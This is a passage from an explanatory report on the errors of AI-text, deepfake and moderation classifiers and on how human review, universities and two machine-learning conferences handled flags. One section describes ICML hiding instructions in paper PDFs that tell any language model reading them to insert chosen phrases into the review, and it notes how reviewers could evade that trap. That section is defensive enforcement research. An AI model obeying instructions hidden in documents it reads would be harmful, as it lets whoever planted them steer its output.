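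Wrongful bans also affect people connected to the banned user. Facebook shut out Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, for 12 days in June 2025, supposedly for breaking its cybersecurity rules. He told the BBC that advice from members of his private support groups had made a difference to other patients' treatment, so the other members lost his help during the ban. When Meta banned an Auckland mother under its rules against child exploitation, she could no longer supervise her teenage daughter's account.

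### The harms of missed cases

The female journalist in the Oversight Board's case was harmed by the opposite error. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of her with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not review either of them promptly. She had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the threats up. It found the threats only after a second complaint, and then permanently disabled the account. She told the board that the harassment had forced her to take security measures that restricted her work and private life.

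The board's decision leaves unclear whether a classifier missed the pictures or flagged them and nobody followed up, but the effect on her was the same. In the first half of 2026, the Lebanese digital-rights group SMEX received 106 requests for help over content targeting women, and it found that platforms had become slower to respond to reports of online violence (SMEX, 2026). Like the complaints about wrongful bans, these cases show that the harm occurs, but not how often.

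Even a very low miss rate leaves a lot of child sexual abuse material online. If the 36 million items that Meta removed in 2025 were 99 percent of the total on its apps, about 360,000 remained. Raising the threshold to protect users like the London teacher would leave more online. Sending doubtful cases to well-trained reviewers could reduce both kinds of error, but it costs the platform money.

Missed fakes also harm people in war. An AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai collapsing had more than 12 million views before X attached a correction, according to Chopra. In Iran, fake emergency alerts circulated beside official ones, and Alimardani and Rigot describe people trying to work out whether a warning meant that bombs were coming. Fakes make genuine evidence easier to dismiss, too. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of parents burying children after the Minab strike,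 which a British member of parliament had posted, was fake. Anyone fooled by that picture had a reason to doubt the real photograph of the graves.

Fraud victims seldom appear in discussions of detector errors. A bank that accepts a faked face in an identity check may open an account or approve a loan in the name of someone who never applied. That person may spend months proving they did not do it, much as a wrongly accused student does. There seem to be no public figures on how many of these victims a better detector would have protected.

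Failing to detect a break-in can also lead to a false accusation. If Meta had noticed that hackers controlled JuneteenthNY's accounts, it could have locked the hackers out before blaming Rodney for what appeared there. Better detection of break-ins would have helped her more than a more lenient moderation classifier.

When grades are competitive, students who do their own work lose out if a university misses AI writing. If only ten students in a class can receive the top grade, and AI wrote three of the ten best essays against the rules, three honest students get a lower grade than they should. The same can happen in university admissions, especially where most applicants submit at least one essay that AI probably wrote, as in the programme Isley and colleagues studied. Students who lose a grade or a place this way normally never find out, so they don't complain and newspapers have no case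 to report.

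## Does human review prevent the harm?

Institutions usually answer complaints about false positives by saying that the software only flags an item and a person decides. Human review can prevent much of the harm if the reviewer has evidence besides the score, time to examine it and the authority to disagree, and doesn't just defer to the software. These conditions often aren't met, and even a reviewer's decision to clear someone may not take effect. Discord's staff could clear a user, but a bug kept the ban in place. Some universities also weaken the review in advance by setting a score above which disciplinary action may follow, as Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*.

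### Washington State's hearing board

Washington State University had already barred instructors from using a detector's output as the only evidence of misconduct. Its hearing board looks for corroboration across several sources, and the university's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* warns that "no single item is expected to stand alone." Yet 33 percent of the board's AI-use cases in 2023–2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because no other evidence supported the detector's result, according to Davis, whose memo of 11 February 2026 cancelled the tool.

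The rule spared those students a penalty, but only after an accusation and a hearing. The 33 percent is not a false-positive rate, because some of the students may have used AI. It also doesn't show that the other two-thirds of the decisions were right. The memo omits the number of cases and the number of students who accepted a penalty without a hearing.

Davis also cited the estimate of 1,485 false flags, students' distress and anger, and the fact that only instructors could see the score. Students therefore could not raise a problem with their work before the instructor did.

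The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* contains a forum post from some instructors who objected to the cancellation, and a reply. The instructors had found the detector a useful first check, which prompted them to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing or look for more concrete evidence. They complained that the memo based much of its case on uses the university already prohibited. They also asked how the university had measured students' distress, and what would replace the detector in writing-heavy online courses. According to the reply, the subscription had come up for renewal mid-semester, instructors should have had more notice, and instructors generally did not rely on the detector alone.

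The objection about prohibited uses is a good one, because the university could have rejected score-only reports before students heard of them and let careful instructors keep using the tool. But a third of the board's AI cases came from instructors who had broken the existing rule, so the university had some reason to doubt that instructors would follow it in future.

### Do reviewers defer to the score?

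People who check a machine's output can trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, finds evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, but notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

Reviewers can also let more errors through when rejecting the AI's answer takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions about emissions figures in company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. A moderator who can uphold a removal with one click but has to justify reversing it might likewise uphold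 more wrong removals.

For a teacher, though, it is usually easier not to pursue a flag. The Cheat Sheet's *New Research*, an issue of a newsletter on academic integrity, describes a 2023 study by Perkins and colleagues, who planted 22 AI-written papers among real coursework. Turnitin flagged 20 of them. The researchers had warned staff that some papers might come from AI, but staff reported only 12. All the planted papers were AI-written, so the result doesn't show how staff would have treated a false flag.

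People may also resist a machine's accusation because accusing someone is unpleasant. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written statements with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. Participants were more likely to reject a verdict the more confident it was, especially when it was "deceptive". Their judgments were never more accurate than the machine's and were sometimes less accurate. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who chose to see an algorithm's verdict followed its accusations more often than people who saw it automatically. A teacher who runs a detector because they suspect a student may therefore be more likely to believe it than one who automatically gets a score for every essay.

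Reviewers may also be less reliable on the cases the software gets wrong. In an image-classification experiment in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), participants who had not seen the model's predictions correctly classified 66 percent of the images the model got right, but only 51 percent of those it got wrong. Seeing a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy more than seeing a correct one raised it.

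*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering more than 41,000 human judgments in ten datasets, including deepfakes, skin lesions and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they usually kept their own answer. They adopted correct advice only 34 percent of the time, and when the advice was wrong, they gave up a correct answer 20 percent of the time.

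Berger and colleagues propose that one person judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, and that a second person decide when the first disagrees with the AI. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it did about 12 points worse in the cases where the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47 percent of the time. A university that mainly wants to avoid false accusations should therefore not copy the tie-break. It could keep the independent first reading and drop the case if that reader disagrees with the flag, but it would miss more AI writing.

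None of these experiments involved a misconduct panel or a moderation team, whose members have more at stake and more practice. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that adding a person corrects the software's errors.

### What people can tell without a detector

A reviewer who ignores the score still has to judge the item. Davis's memo cites Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, on expert readers. They hired nine people to read English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7 percent of the human ones. These four did little better than chance, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, a habit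 that could lead reviewers to wrongly flag work by students who are taught to write formally.

Five readers who often used language models for writing caught, on average, 92.7 percent of the same AI articles and flagged 4 percent of the human ones. Their individual false-positive rates ranged from 1.3 to 12 percent, and one reader flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in a single batch. The majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. A majority flagged none of the 150 human articles, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 2 percent. The human articles came from publications such as The New York Times, so student essays might be harder or easier to judge.

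In the earlier Washington State example with 2 percent AI writing, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate produced 1,456 false flags and 2,525 correct ones. The table shows the effect of adding one reviewer who performs at Russell and colleagues' average rates, if the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's.

| Who reviews the flags | False flags upheld | Correct flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are correct |
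|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,456 | 2,525 | 63% |
| A reader with little experience of AI writing | 753 | 1,432 | 66% |
| An expert who judges every paper | 58 | 2,341 | 98% |
| An expert who accepts half the flags unread | 757 | 2,433 | 76% |

An inexperienced reader clears about half of the honest students who were flagged, but also nearly half of the dishonest ones, so an upheld flag is hardly more reliable than the detector's flag alone. An expert reader makes upheld flags much more reliable, but most of that benefit disappears if the expert accepts half the flags without reading the papers. All three of these results are too favourable if the reviewer and the detector tend to make the same mistakes.

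Expert review can be inexpensive. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, so having five expert readers check each of the 3,981 flagged papers would cost about $40,000 a term. The readers would judge independently only if they saw the flagged papers mixed with unflagged ones and didn't see the scores.

Suspicion can harm applicants even when nobody accuses them. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. The officers' guesses were only moderately accurate (an AUC of 70 percent). They still gave lower marks to essays they thought AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant whose own writing reminds an officer of ChatGPT could lose marks this way and have no finding to appeal.

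People are also poor at identifying deepfakes unaided. Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) correctly judged about 63 percent of the videos in one collection and 60 percent in another, and were overconfident. When they watched the same videos again after learning the correct answers, their accuracy rose to about 68 percent on both collections. They missed fewer fakes but called genuine videos fake about as often as before. *Is this real?* compared people with algorithms and found that people did no better than chance on pictures of faces but beat the algorithm on videos.

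Combining human judgment with a model's can improve accuracy. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people alone judged 66 percent of videos correctly and a leading model judged 65 percent correctly. People who saw the model's estimate after making their own guess, and could then revise it, reached 73 percent. But people can also do much worse than the model advising them. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people knew their advice came from a model that was right 90 percent of the time, but they were right only 65 percent of the time.

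### Checking a fact and repeating a judgment

Human review works much better when the reviewer can look up the answer. The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, searched submissions to its 2026 meeting for references to nonexistent papers. According to ICLR's retrospective, software extracted the references and compared them with several bibliographic databases and web search results. The software had a "significant false positive rate" and would, for instance, flag a real paper if the submission had translated its foreign title into English.

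The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked all of them again by hand, so at least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected papers with confirmed invented references, and authors could appeal. The retrospective doesn't report how many flags were false or how many appeals succeeded, but the procedure could handle many false flags because the people checking could search for the cited paper themselves, and an author could answer a false flag by producing it.

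The organisers treated AI-written peer reviews differently because they considered detectors far from perfect and did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI only to polish their writing. They ran two detectors on every review, more than 75,000 in total, and told area chairs which ones both tools had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat a flag as one sign of a review's quality, alongside faults such as excessive brevity, and a flag alone led to no penalty.

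Social media users often doubt that a person has reviewed their case. In June 2026, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on a banned account. Many of the 750 public comments in the case came from people who believed that Meta had banned them automatically and rejected their appeals without human oversight. Some reported receiving a rejection within moments. The board calls these reports anecdotal. A fast rejection doesn't prove that software made the decision, but it leaves a human reviewer little time to read the appeal.

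The board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if the company reruns the same automated process on the same decision. With the same input, the process repeats every error, which makes it the extreme case of a second detector that shares the first one's errors. The board wants users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritise human review of borderline cases, particularly where a single violation can end an account.

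Meta added an option for people appealing against hate-speech removals to explain what they had meant. In February 2024, about eight in ten of more than seven million appellants used it, according to the Oversight Board's earlier paper on automation. One in three of those users said the post was a joke. Spending one minute on each of that month's appeals would take about 730 full-time reviewers. Meta could afford to employ that many, but a minute may not be enough to judge a joke in an unfamiliar dialect.

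Having a person make the first decision doesn't settle what evidence should be enough for a ban. On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board announced a case in which Meta disabled an Instagram account after a human reviewer assessed its profile picture, which showed Romanian fascist leaders. Meta told the board that it can sometimes base such a decision on a single element of a profile (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The board has not yet decided the case.

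### Who has to prove what?

A student accused of plagiarism can show that the matching passage is a quotation, that the essay cites the source, or that the words are a common phrase, but a student flagged by an AI-text detector has no matching source to discuss. As the education-software company Anthology (2025) points out, AI-generated text matches no existing work.

Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a score such as "98% AI-generated" has several possible meanings, so it may be unclear what the student has to rebut. He also distinguishes classifying a text from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector classifies the text, but a student who wants to be cleared usually has to provide something close to certification.

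In practice, accused students have to supply evidence of how they wrote the essay. Each wrongly flagged student must therefore prove that the work is their own, but Do argues that the burden of proof should rest with the process. Drafts, version history and a conversation about the argument can all help, and Hao adds keystroke logs and video recordings of the writing session. None of these is conclusive, since a student could retype a chatbot's answer, and a student who did not think to keep records will have none to show.

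A panel can easily give missing drafts too much weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of honest students and 40 percent of those who used AI can produce convincing drafts. Students who used AI would then be twice as likely to have none (60 percent against 30). In the Washington State example, where 63 percent of flags are correct, missing drafts would raise the chance that AI wrote a flagged paper to 78 percent, so more than one in five flagged students without drafts would still be innocent.

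## What did two conferences check in 2026 before they punished people?

Two large machine-learning conferences rejected hundreds of papers in 2026 after software indicated that somebody had broken a rule on AI use. Both published what they had checked beforehand, which universities and platforms rarely do. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) ran a commercial AI-text detector on position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, then searched the reviews for phrases a language model would have copied from those instructions.

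### Position papers at NeurIPS

In its position paper track, NeurIPS let authors use AI in their research and for copy-editing and similarly minor changes, but people had to write the paper itself. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, according to their account on the NeurIPS blog (NeurIPS, 2026).

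Pangram divides a paper into windows, by default 250 to 350 words long. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Pangram can flag a window when AI wrote only part of it, so a paper can score 100 percent even if a person wrote some of the text.

On the first run, Pangram gave 273 of 969 papers (28.2 percent) a score of 100 percent. This surprised the chairs, because Pangram had detected AI generation in only 1 percent of the papers accepted by ICLR that year. As a control, they tested 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. These papers resemble many position papers in style and content. None scored 50 percent or more. Of 204 FAccT papers from 2025, 1 percent scored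 that high.

A small amount of AI writing could still cause a long window of mostly human writing to be flagged, so the chairs repeated the run with windows of about 100 words.

| Window length | Papers scoring at least 50% | Papers scoring at least 90% | Papers scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The number of papers scoring at least 90 percent fell from about 415 with the default windows to 123 when the same papers were run with shorter ones. Shorter windows separate human passages from AI ones, which would lower the scores of mixed papers. They also give the detector less text to judge at a time, so it misses more AI writing. To measure those misses, the chairs tried both settings on ten position papers generated by ChatGPT. All ten scored 100 percent with the default windows, but only seven scored at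 least 90 percent with the shorter ones.

If AI had written every submission that first scored at least 90 percent, and 70 percent of them had kept such a score, the share scoring that high would have fallen to about 30 percent. It fell to 12.7 percent, so many submissions probably mixed human and AI writing. But the 70 percent estimate comes from only ten papers, and the true rate could be as low as 35 percent. In that case, misses alone would explain nearly the whole drop.

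The chairs also tested the rule's boundary by taking a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and having GPT-5.5 work on it in permitted, forbidden and borderline ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, which the rule allowed. It flagged clearly forbidden uses, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20 percent or less.

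The chairs based their decisions on the shorter windows.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors had declared that they used no AI, or had declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
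| 80 to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof |

There was no ordinary right of appeal for the 178 rejected papers, which made up 18.4 percent of all submissions. For the other 123, authors had until 15 June to send a version history showing the paper before and after AI editing. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

### How much the control papers support

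By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 159 papers puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at about 1.9 percent. At that rate, about 18 of the 969 submissions would have scored 50 percent or more if people had written them all unaided. Pangram gave more than 600 such a score, whichever windows the chairs used. The control is therefore enough to show that many submissions contained a lot of AI text, but it doesn't rule out a few innocent papers among the 178.

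The true rate is probably much lower than 1.9 percent. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts, which puts the upper limit at 0.11 percent, or about one paper in 969. In the same test, how often Pangram missed rewritten abstracts depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them. An author's chance of getting caught may therefore have depended partly on which chatbot the author used.

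Unlike the track's submissions, which were of every quality, the control papers had all passed peer review. People writing in 2026 have also read a lot of AI prose and may have picked up some of its habits. The chairs reported the control only for the default windows, but this probably matters little, since shorter windows lowered the scores in every comparison they published.

Requiring a high score across the whole paper also protects authors when the detector misjudges a single section. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a roughly 5,000-word essay that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram rated the whole essay 100 percent human, but rated a 300-word section 100 percent AI when he submitted it alone. In a paper of the same length, one such section would add only about six percentage points to the score.

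The evidence is thinnest for authors who used AI as the rule allowed. Tests on papers from 2022 can't show how Pangram treats writing that a language model has copy-edited. Only the ten passages tested this, and even with no false positives among them, the true false-positive rate could still be 26 percent per passage. A wrongful rejection is less likely than a false positive on a single passage, because most of a paper's windows would have to be flagged for it to reach 80 percent, but the chairs did not test any complete copy-edited papers.

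### From AI text to a broken rule

Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, gives a hypothetical numerical example of the problem Las Vergnas raised, that a detector can't tell whose ideas a text contains. In her example, 40 percent of authors let AI do both the thinking and the writing, 20 percent have AI write up their own ideas, and the rest write their own papers. About two-thirds of the papers that a nearly perfect detector flagged would then come from authors who let AI do the thinking.

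In her model, only papers whose authors let AI do the thinking deserve rejection. Rejecting every flagged paper is worthwhile if:

share of flagged papers that deserve rejection > cost of a wrongful rejection / (cost of a wrongful rejection + cost of a wrongful acceptance)

If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the right-hand side is also two-thirds, so rejecting a flagged paper is exactly as good as accepting it. If authors who wrote up their own ideas with AI made up 25 percent instead of 20, only 62 percent of flagged papers would deserve rejection, and the conference should not reject on the flag alone. She stresses that all these figures are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on things that no detector measures.

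The chairs can answer part of this objection, because their rule prohibited AI writing even when the ideas were the author's own. They acknowledge that responsible and irresponsible users of AI are often indistinguishable. They reject papers from both because reviewers cannot know whether anyone has verified AI-written text, so submitting it shifts the work of checking to them. The chairs also judged that they could not rely on authors' declarations when so many papers appeared to break the rule.

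This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it doesn't show that a particular paper broke it. The chairs concede that their terms are ambiguous, and they class heavy line editing and translation as borderline. A researcher who drafted a paper in Portuguese and had AI translate it might get a high score and still fairly claim to have followed the rule. Jessica's post says Pangram detected the rejected papers as fully AI-generated, but only about 21 papers scored 100 percent with the shorter windows.

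The additional conditions for rejection are harder to defend than the 90 percent threshold. About 123 papers scored at least 90 percent, but the chairs list only 77 under that rule, so they presumably counted the other 46 under the additional conditions. They would then have rejected about 55 lower-scoring papers because of the authors' other submissions or declarations. A second flagged paper is weak corroboration because a detector can wrongly flag the same writer repeatedly. An author could also have a paper rejected because of a co-author's separate submission.

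Authors who declared no AI use faced rejection at 50 percent, while those who admitted using it were safe below 80 percent unless they failed to declare it properly. The lower threshold catches authors who lied, but the control is directly relevant because that threshold also applies to those who told the truth. None of the 159 control papers reached 50 percent.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML assigned each reviewer of its main papers to one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban without an AI-text detector. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in its PDF telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in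 the review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the review, the phrases would usually be there.

Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden instruction.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, had worked out why this approach limits false positives. The organisers choose the phrases at random, so a reviewer's style has no influence on the choice. If a human-written review happens to contain m of a dictionary's N phrases, the chance that one randomly chosen phrase is among them is m/N. For two different phrases, it is:

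m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If every review contained eight of the 170,000 phrases by coincidence, the chance of a false flag would be about 1 in 516 million per review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the chance of even one false flag among them would be about 0.0001. The figure of eight is invented, but the organisers' own calculation also gave 0.0001 for all the reviews together.

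Rao and colleagues also checked the theory on 10,022 conference reviews from 2021 and 28,028 from 2024, none of which had hidden phrases. In one test, they assigned each review a technical term from a list of 1,000. The average review contained between four and five of the terms, so the theory predicts false flags on slightly under 0.5 percent of reviews, and they found about 0.4 percent. In another test, they assigned each review an invented citation from a list of 109,989, and no review contained its assigned citation.

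ICML's search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the 506 reviewers. Under ICML's rules, authors must nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and a reviewer who fails in their duties may have all their papers rejected. The reviewers' co-authors lost these papers too, although nobody had accused the co-authors of anything.

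Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless violations. A reviewer could remove the phrases or rewrite the text. A model could also fail to follow the instruction, although most models tested followed it more than 80 percent of the time. The method was also public for almost the whole review period.

The 506 reviewers caught were between 4 and 5 percent of those under the ban. Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that excluded reviewers already caught, and 22.5 percent of respondents who said they were under the ban admitted using a language model. If those respondents were typical, the search caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule. This estimate is rough because a small fraction of reviewers answered and some may have concealed their use.

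Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of reviews, and it rated only 52.2 percent of those for papers under the ban as human-written. Some of the rest may not be violations, because they include reviews that Pangram labelled "mixed", and Isley and colleagues found that Pangram's false-positive rate is much higher when "mixed" counts as AI use. If ICML had punished everyone whose review was not rated human, it might have acted on about 25,000 reviews instead of 795.

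### An estimated rate and a calculated one

ICML had stronger evidence than NeurIPS, but for a narrower claim. NeurIPS tested a vendor's detector on similar papers from another conference, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how closely those papers resemble its own submissions. ICML's calculation doesn't depend on that resemblance. If reviewers began writing more like chatbots, Pangram might make more mistakes, but the chance of a reviewer using two randomly chosen phrases would stay tiny as long as each review contained few phrases from the dictionary.

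The 0.0001 figure covers only coincidence, not a software bug that assigns the wrong phrases to a paper or phrases that came from a permitted tool. ICML's ban made an exception for accidental use of AI in web search and grammar checkers. Human checking should catch some of these errors, but the organisers do not say how many flags it overturned. NeurIPS asked 123 authors for proof, and there also seems to be no public count of how many cleared themselves.

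Hidden instructions can also cast suspicion on authors. NeurIPS later used them to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to chatbots, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, Sören Auer, rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to influence its review. He changed his mind after finding them in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who never asks might still penalise it. Auer also objects that the traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-generated reviews.

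The NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. Another reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. ICML's calculation depends on choosing phrases at random from a long list, so it would not apply if NeurIPS reused a few everyday phrases. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

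ICML, unlike NeurIPS, tested whether its rule made a difference. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the permissive rule to the ban. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores, and ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive rule. This suggests that banning limited AI help with reading and polishing had little effect on which papers ICML accepted. The experiment does not show whether fully AI-generated reviews are harmless, because both rules prohibited them.

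## What should be shown before a classifier is used against people?

NeurIPS and ICML gathered evidence before they rejected papers, but each had to decide for itself how much evidence was enough. Colleges, newsrooms and platforms could instead follow a common sequence of steps. The order matters because at each step the institution commits to a decision it might otherwise change after seeing the results, such as what counts as an error or how many errors are acceptable.

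### Define the offence and who is innocent of it

An institution should first write down what the tool is meant to detect and which rule it will help enforce. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a framework for academic publishing, treats permitted uses of AI as the innocent class and prohibited ones as the target. A detector that catches wholly AI-written reviews gets no credit if it also flags permitted language editing. By the same logic, a college that allows AI for grammar has to count a flag on a grammar-checked essay as a false positive, even though AI did change the text.

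Such flags could be common. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts to which language models had made "extremely minor" edits. After edits by Llama 2, an old and small model, Pangram flagged 43 percent of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65 percent. When Karr and colleagues had AI lightly edit human abstracts in a way that guidelines would allow, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Yet Pangram flagged none of the ten passages that NeurIPS used AI to proofread or copy-edit. The rate evidently depends on the editing tool and on the detector's version and settings, so a college would have to test the kinds of help its own rule allows.

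### Fix the cap before choosing the tool

Jabarian and Imas call the highest acceptable false-positive rate a policy cap. The institution first picks the cap, then finds the threshold for each detector that keeps false positives within it on a set of human-written texts. It then compares how much AI text the detectors miss at those thresholds. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* includes a final check that the miss rate is also acceptable, because a detector that flags nothing meets any cap.

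Comparing detectors at the same score makes no sense because each has its own scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false-positive rates for several older, open detectors on one benchmark. At a cutoff of 0.5, Binoculars flagged none of the human texts and GLTR flagged 99.3 percent, but at 0.95 GLTR flagged only 0.05 percent.

A cap on false flags can also rule out a tool that looks good on average. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed at most 3 percent of the AI passages under a cap of 1 percent, but it missed all of them under a cap of 0.5 percent. It had apparently given about 14 of the 1,992 human passages the same top scores as most AI passages, so it could get below 0.7 percent only by flagging nothing. Pangram missed 1 to 2 percent even under the strictest cap, 0.01 percent. However, a single false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05 percent, so the sample was too small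 to show that any detector meets that cap.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that with a strict cap on false positives in education, detectors would be unlikely to flag Grammarly users. The tests on lightly edited texts cast doubt on this. A cap limits errors only on the kind of text used to set the threshold, and all their human passages date from before 2020.

### Collect innocent items from the population to be judged

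A threshold that produces few false positives on one collection of texts may produce many on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set the threshold of an open version of Pangram so that it flagged 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The detector flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them more than the writing did. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged almost none of a sample of these pages, so a detector can keep false positives low on new material, but the researchers knew this only because they tested it on those pages.

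A college's best source of essays known to be written by people is its own archive from before ChatGPT. A newsroom could test a deepfake detector on photographers' original files after sending them through the apps that usually compress its material. A platform could have several people who know the dialect used in its posts judge a random sample of them.

The institution also has to decide in advance which results count as a flag. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI use and accepted lower-confidence results, the false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

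### From cap to accusations at one college

A hypothetical college has 4,000 students who each submit ten essays a year, for a total of 40,000. It bans all AI writing help and will accept at most 20 false flags a year, even if every student is honest. The detector's false positive rate therefore can't exceed 20 in 40,000, or 0.05 percent. At that rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays before graduating has about a 2 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

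If a detector flags none of 6,000 human essays, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 0.05 percent. But a good detector could easily flag one essay by chance and fail a test that allows no flags. With a larger sample, the college can allow a flag or two and still keep the upper limit within the cap.

| Human essays tested | Flags allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
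|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 55% |
| 9,500 | 1 | 75% |
| 12,600 | 2 | 87% |

The college chooses 12,600 essays and sets the threshold on 20,000 other archived essays, because a threshold chosen to suit particular essays will look better on those essays than on new ones. It runs the 20,000 through the detector and places the threshold just above the second-highest score. If a new human essay resembles the archive, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20,001. The detector flags it only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false flag is about 0.01 percent. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* uses the same method with a looser limit, placing its main threshold at the 99th percentile of human scores.

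Suppose the detector then flags one of the 12,600 test essays. The observed rate is 0.008 percent and the upper limit is about 0.038 percent, so the detector passes. If AI writes 10 percent of next year's essays, the college should expect about three false flags among the 36,000 essays written by people, or about 14 if the true rate is at the upper limit. If the detector catches 60 percent of the AI essays, it will produce 2,400 correct flags. At an hour per flag, a misconduct panel would need more than a full-time employee's working year to review them.

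These limits are slightly too low, because the archive contains several essays by the same students and the detector's errors may cluster by student. The college should at least keep all of one student's essays in the same sample. It would have a bigger problem if it allowed AI for grammar, because nobody in the archive used a chatbot. It would have to ask volunteers to write with the permitted tools, and even if the detector flagged none of 300 such essays, the upper limit would still be 1 percent. The college could then show that it meets its cap for students who avoid AI, but not for those who use it as the rule allows.

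### Check groups, languages, formats and lengths

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate for some writers or file types. The college should therefore test separately by first language, disability, subject, file format and length, though it will seldom have enough essays to confirm that each group's error rate is within the cap. If it tests 600 archived essays by dyslexic students and none is flagged, that rules out only error rates above 0.5 percent, ten times the cap.

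A college can learn more from the same essays by also looking at scores below the threshold. If dyslexic students wrote 3 percent of the archived essays but 12 percent of those scoring in the top 1 percent, they probably face a higher risk of false flags, even if none of their essays crossed the threshold. Several colleges could also pool their archives.

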